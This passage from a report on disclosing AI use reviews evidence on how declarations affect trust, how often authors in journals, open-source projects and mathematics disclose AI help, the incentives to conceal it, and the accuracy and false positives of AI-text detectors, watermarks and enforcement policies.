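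Disclosure can also be useful without raising trust. Both the one-line and the detailed disclosures in the news experiment led readers to check sources more often, although interviews suggested that they checked mainly because the topic interested them. Readers also suggested improvements to the labels, including details that appear only on request and explicit "no AI" labels (Prajod, 2026, *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*). The requests for a "no AI" label are consistent with other evidence that some readers think less of authors who use AI.

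### Why the results disagree

The reviewers' familiarity with AI is the best explanation for the difference between the two companies. If non-users at Microsoft had penalised AI use as heavily as non-adopters at the Chinese company, and users as lightly as adopters, the expected average with 97.8% users would be (0.978 × −0.02) + (0.022 × −0.46), or about −0.03. Butler and colleagues found −0.034. The close match is partly luck, given the wide interval, and the two studies didn't define AI use identically, but the Microsoft result is still what the Chinese one would lead us to expect.

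Familiarity with AI can't explain everything. In the Arizona experiments, even frequent AI users had less trust in people who disclosed using it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed practitioners who had experience with AI-written pull requests, and nearly 65% still reported lower initial trust in them. Reviewing AI's mistakes could increase distrust even if using AI reduces it.

The prominence of a declaration probably matters too. A red warning above a science post is much harder to miss than the last sentence of a commit message. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe earlier research in which larger, more noticeable fact-checking labels had stronger effects on both the labelled headlines and the unlabelled ones around them. The Microsoft experiment can't rule out this explanation because it didn't record who noticed the AI sentence. But a project can't simply protect honest contributors by making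 declarations easy to overlook, because reviewers would then miss the information too.

People may also assume that AI did more of the work than it did. The Decoder describes a study of news headlines in which an "AI-generated" label made readers sceptical if it was undefined or defined as full generation, but not if it was defined as assistance. Authors therefore have a good reason to say exactly what they used AI for. Overestimating AI's role doesn't explain the disagreement over code, though, because both companies' experiments described the AI as assisting a human author. In the Arizona experiments, admitting to using AI only for proofreading still reduced trust.

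The findings disagree partly because they concern different outcomes. At the Chinese company, AI use lowered ratings of the author but not of the code. Declaring AI use did not make the policy messages less persuasive. In an experiment reviewed by Rahman and colleagues, Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that an AI model had written the code they were repairing. Those students put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. A reviewer could therefore trust a declared AI user less, check the code more carefully and still accept it. The declaration would then harm the author's reputation but serve its purpose of prompting more careful checking.

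Both companies' experiments measured competence, so the choice of outcome can't explain why their results differ. Neither measured trust as the Arizona experiments did. Microsoft's engineers might consider AI users as capable as anyone else but feel less sure that those users had read their own code.

### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

A better experiment would randomise familiarity with AI. An organisation about to introduce an AI assistant could give it to a random half of its reviewers six months before the rest, and have both groups review the same code before the second group got access. If the trust penalty shrank only among reviewers with the assistant, the likely cause would be using AI rather than the attitudes of people who choose to use it. Few software companies still have enough non-users for this, so journal editors or forum moderators might be better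 subjects.

Each reviewer would judge one submission with no statement about AI, a statement that AI had assisted, or a statement that AI had written most of it. Some of the statements would also describe the author's checks. The group with no statement is important because the Microsoft experiment compared AI use with an explicit denial, whereas most people who don't declare AI use say nothing about it. Half of the statements would appear in the description and half in a prominent banner, and a final question would test whether reviewers had noticed them.

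The submissions would contain known faults, so that the researchers could compare how many each group found. They would also record trust in the author, ratings of the work, time spent and the decision to accept or reject. They would need roughly 160 people in each group they compare for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty the size of the Chinese company's, and almost 1,600 per group for a penalty of 0.1.

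If people with the assistant stopped penalising authors for declaring AI use even when the banner was prominent, projects could expect such authors to lose less trust as more reviewers used AI. If people who noticed the statement still penalised authors, the Microsoft result would probably be due more to the statement being easy to miss than to a change in attitudes.

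## Whether people follow the rules and whether the rules can be enforced

People often break rules that require them to declare AI use, partly because declaring it can make others trust them less and hiding it is usually safe. At a group of cancer journals that made disclosure compulsory, fewer than a quarter of authors complied. Mathematicians declare AI use much more often, and began doing so before most of their journals required it. Detectors can now find a lot of undeclared text, but where generated text is rare, even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people's writing.

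### How often people declare AI use

Raskin and colleagues checked 1,779 of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of them, and in another 1.6% only after a maintainer asked. The researchers didn't report how often maintainers asked, so the 1.6% doesn't show how contributors respond when asked.

This sample probably makes contributors look less honest than they are. Contributors who declare AI use and describe careful tests are less likely to have their work flagged as slop, and so less likely to be in the sample. Some projects don't require disclosure, and in a project that bans AI, such as Click, disclosing it means admitting to breaking the rules. Some authors who disclosed nothing may not have used AI. The low rate of protest, 4.1% of authors, is weak evidence of guilt, because a newcomer whose work is rejected within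 hours may give up.

Disclosure in published papers was even rarer. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 3,556 of 5,114 leading journals required disclosure in January 2025. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 mentioned AI help with writing in their methods or acknowledgements. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when word patterns suggested that about 40 papers used AI for every one that disclosed it.

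That ratio probably overstates the rule-breaking. He and Bu's method can't distinguish AI-generated passages from light AI polishing, which some journals don't require authors to declare. Their count may also have missed disclosures in a separate section before the references, where many journals ask for them.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over manuscripts submitted to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) and flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. In *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, Price (2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it. That could be several times the rate He and Bu found. AACR requires the disclosure at submission, which may prompt authors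 who would otherwise forget.

Russell and colleagues found that newspapers also rarely disclosed AI use, but it's impossible to tell from the articles whether reporters hid it from their editors or the editors knew and didn't tell readers.

### Why mathematicians declare more

The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

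De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, gives more detail. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, looked at all 152 new preprints in two fields during one week of September:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
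| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

These are shares of all papers, whereas the AACR figure concerns authors who used AI. If nearly every mathematician now uses AI, a disclosure rate of one half means about half of them still don't disclose it. De Bie suspects the declared share is lower than actual use. The journal data are also much older. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, so He and Bu's 0.43% is probably out of date.

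Compulsory disclosure can't explain much of the rise in mathematics. In late October, Kretschmer was still urging journals and conferences to require detailed statements (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026). In the essay's own statement, he says he used a chatbot to check facts, find legal precedents, recall words and assemble the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer plans to make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of the year.

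One likely reason is that mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author, so admitting to AI use does less to weaken trust in the result. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a long-standing norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An author who has done all this has less to fear from declaring AI use. But the document also warns that AI can now produce arguments that the person who asked for them can't understand or verify.

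Mathematicians may also think AI's contribution is worth reporting. If a model finds the key step of a proof, other mathematicians will want to know, but few readers care that a chatbot edited an abstract. If Schilke and Reimann are right about why disclosure lowers trust, a disclosure statement should reduce trust less as more papers include one. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

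### When concealment pays

For someone who cares only about the consequences, concealing AI use pays when

*L* > *p* × *P*

Here *L* is the loss from declaring AI use, *p* is the chance of being caught concealing it, and *P* is the penalty if caught. Suppose that an author would lose 10 points of reputation by declaring AI use, while concealing it carries a 5% chance of a 100-point penalty. The author would then lose only 5 points on average by concealing it, so concealment is the better choice.

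The journal or project could reverse this by raising the chance of detection above 10%, raising the penalty above 200, or reducing the loss from declaring AI use to less than 5. More detection usually means more false accusations, and a heavier penalty does more harm to each person falsely accused. Reducing the loss harms no innocent author, which is a good argument for promises like SPECTRE's never to hold disclosure against anyone. But a project can't easily control its reviewers' first impressions, which Rahman and colleagues found were usually worse for AI-written changes.

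A ban on AI means people lose much more by being honest. If an accepted patch is worth 50 points to its sender and declaring AI use means certain rejection, the sender does better by concealing it unless the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. The penalty also varies from person to person. Somebody who never plans to return might lose only 5 points from being banned, so if declaring AI use would lose them 10 points, they do better to conceal it even when they are certain to be caught. A professor who would lose 1,000 points has good reason to be honest even if the chance of being caught is only 5%.

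He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose AI use because they fear harsher reviews, and that others don't know the rules or how much AI use requires a statement. A clear question on the submission form would help authors who don't know the rules more than a heavier penalty would.

### How detectors work

A detector scores a text and labels it AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-generated text but also flags more human writing.

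*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) divides detectors into three families. The simplest detectors measure how easily a language model can predict each word, since generated text tends to be more predictable. "Zero-shot" detectors also use a model's predictions, but in more elaborate ways, such as comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the same words. Classifiers learn the difference from large collections of human and generated text.

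Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors of AI-generated text. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, while GPTZero relies on how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT was released. Three recent AI models wrote the generated texts, half from a short prompt and half in imitation of a particular author.

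| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Generated from a short prompt and missed | Generated in an author's style and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

All three missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing, which matters most to journals.

An error rate of zero in 495 passages is excellent, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 mistakes in 10,000 human texts. The 99 human authors were also well-known writers, so the test can't show how accurate the detectors are on text by beginners or people writing in a second language.

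*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the same three companies' detectors a year earlier on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews. In every genre, the commercial detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the passages, while a free detector called RoBERTa flagged between 31% and 78%. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same texts, so someone who has to set a threshold in advance might get worse results.

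Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding what rate of false accusations is tolerable, then comparing how much generated text each detector catches within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram caught generated text reliably.

### What it means to be flagged

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 texts, catches 90% of the generated ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. As with readers' suspicions on Reddit and LinkedIn, the share of accusations that are wrong depends on how common generated text is:

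| Share of texts that are generated | Generated texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |

AACR's abstracts resemble the first row, and Pangram's estimate for Reddit replies matches the second. A lower error rate helps most where generated text is rare. AACR's detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT was released. At that rate, the number of human texts flagged in the second row would fall from 98 to about 22, which is 11% of all flagged texts.

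Text correctly flagged as AI-generated may not break any rule. AACR's detector couldn't distinguish text written entirely by AI from text that AI had translated or edited, so an author flagged for permitted polishing may have nothing to declare. The accused also have little to argue against. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can cite evidence of copying, but an AI detector can only give a verdict and a score.

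### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known warning about AI detectors comes from a 2023 test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Those detectors are now old, but many free ones still make the same kind of mistake.

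Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged as AI-generated ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. After professional human editors improved the same manuscripts, one detector's error rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% and another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. An author who pays a human editor may therefore be more or less likely to be wrongly flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses. The study didn't include native speakers, so it can't show whether they would be wrongly flagged less often.

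Evidence for other groups is weaker. Chambers and Kelley ran an AI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others, and the gap remained when they compared passages of equal length. But the detector dated from 2019, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

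AACR's detector flagged authors at institutions in English-speaking countries less than half as often as other authors. It had made very few mistakes on older abstracts, so most of this gap probably reflects real differences in AI use rather than bias in the detector. Strict enforcement would still fall mainly on people writing in a second language, many of whom may have wanted only help with their English.

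### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI model adds as it writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key would choose about 100 of 200 words from the favoured half, and rarely more than 115. A watermarked text might contain 140, which would be very strong evidence that it was watermarked. In a 20-word comment, the same proportion would be 14 favoured words, but people would reach that number by chance in about one comment in 17.

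Code is harder to watermark than prose because the programming language determines many of the symbols. Editing or translating a text can also weaken its watermark. A watermark can show that a particular model produced a text, but a missing one doesn't show that a person wrote it, since some models don't add watermarks. According to Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI held back new detection tools because it feared stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing.

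A signed record of origin uses cryptography to show that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. This helps trace who released a piece of software, but it can't prove that a person wrote the file, because anyone can sign a chatbot's answer. An AI tool could sign its own output, which would help honest users document what they did, but dishonest users could leave the record out. Saved drafts can support a falsely accused writer's account, though they aren't proof either.

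Neither a watermark nor a signature shows that anyone checked the work.

### Bans, public naming and arXiv's penalty

Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against slop in the open-source policies they studied. Closing pull requests accounted for 48.4% of them, banning or blocking users for 20.8%, and forbidding fully autonomous agents for 13.8%. A few projects also threaten to name offenders publicly.

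Wrongly closing a pull request does limited harm, because the contributor can usually explain and try again. Closing one is also a weak deterrent, since the sender loses only one patch. A ban hurts a regular contributor far more than a stranger, who can open a new account, as Stenberg found at curl. Public naming affects people's reputations in other projects and perhaps their job applications, so it needs much stronger evidence than a maintainer's impression. Such evidence is rare. Maintainers cited an AI tool's signature or a message it had left behind in only seven of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined.

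Some projects use rules that don't depend on who wrote the code. A bot used by Refined GitHub, a browser extension, closes pull requests whose descriptions contain no proof of testing, and invites people who did test their work to add a screenshot or video. A determined cheat could fake this evidence, but an honest contributor can comply without having to prove that they didn't use AI.

A journal or conference can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. A desk-rejected conference paper may have to wait months for the next suitable deadline. At AACR, manuscripts with flagged text were much more likely to be rejected before peer review, wherever their authors worked. Those papers may have been worse, so the rejections weren't necessarily a punishment.

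arXiv has a harsher penalty for unchecked generated text. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check what a model produced, they receive a one-year ban, according to Rieck, in *Scholarship in the Age of AI*. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. A chatbot's message to its user, left in the middle of a paragraph, would presumably count as such evidence.

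arXiv's rule punishes authors for not checking their work, whether or not they disclosed using AI. It should produce few false accusations, because moderators need more evidence than an AI detector's score. It catches only authors who leave obvious signs that they didn't check, so the chance of punishment is low. But authors can avoid the penalty by reading their papers carefully, which is what arXiv wants.

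### Whether adopting a policy changes behaviour

He and Bu found that AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. This shows little about disclosure, because most of the policies allow AI and only require authors to declare it. About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so this doesn't suggest that the policies worked. The researchers didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect papers already in print.

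After AACR's journals banned peer reviewers from using AI in late 2023, the number of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-generated fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but the counts show a drop of 26%, which chance could explain. The number then began to rise, and the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews in 2024.

The results for software are more encouraging. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that open-source projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, as well as differences in code quality. This is only an association. Projects that write a policy may already have more attentive maintainers or more contributors who use AI, and either could increase disclosure. A policy may also lead people to disclose more of their AI use without changing how carefully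 they check the code.

De Bie individually emailed everyone who had written one of the 152 preprints, about 300 people, and politely requested a statement on AI use, or a better one if the preprint already had one. He received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their paper, though some refused to name the model they had used. De Bie had planned to continue for a second week but stopped after the first because writing the emails took so long.
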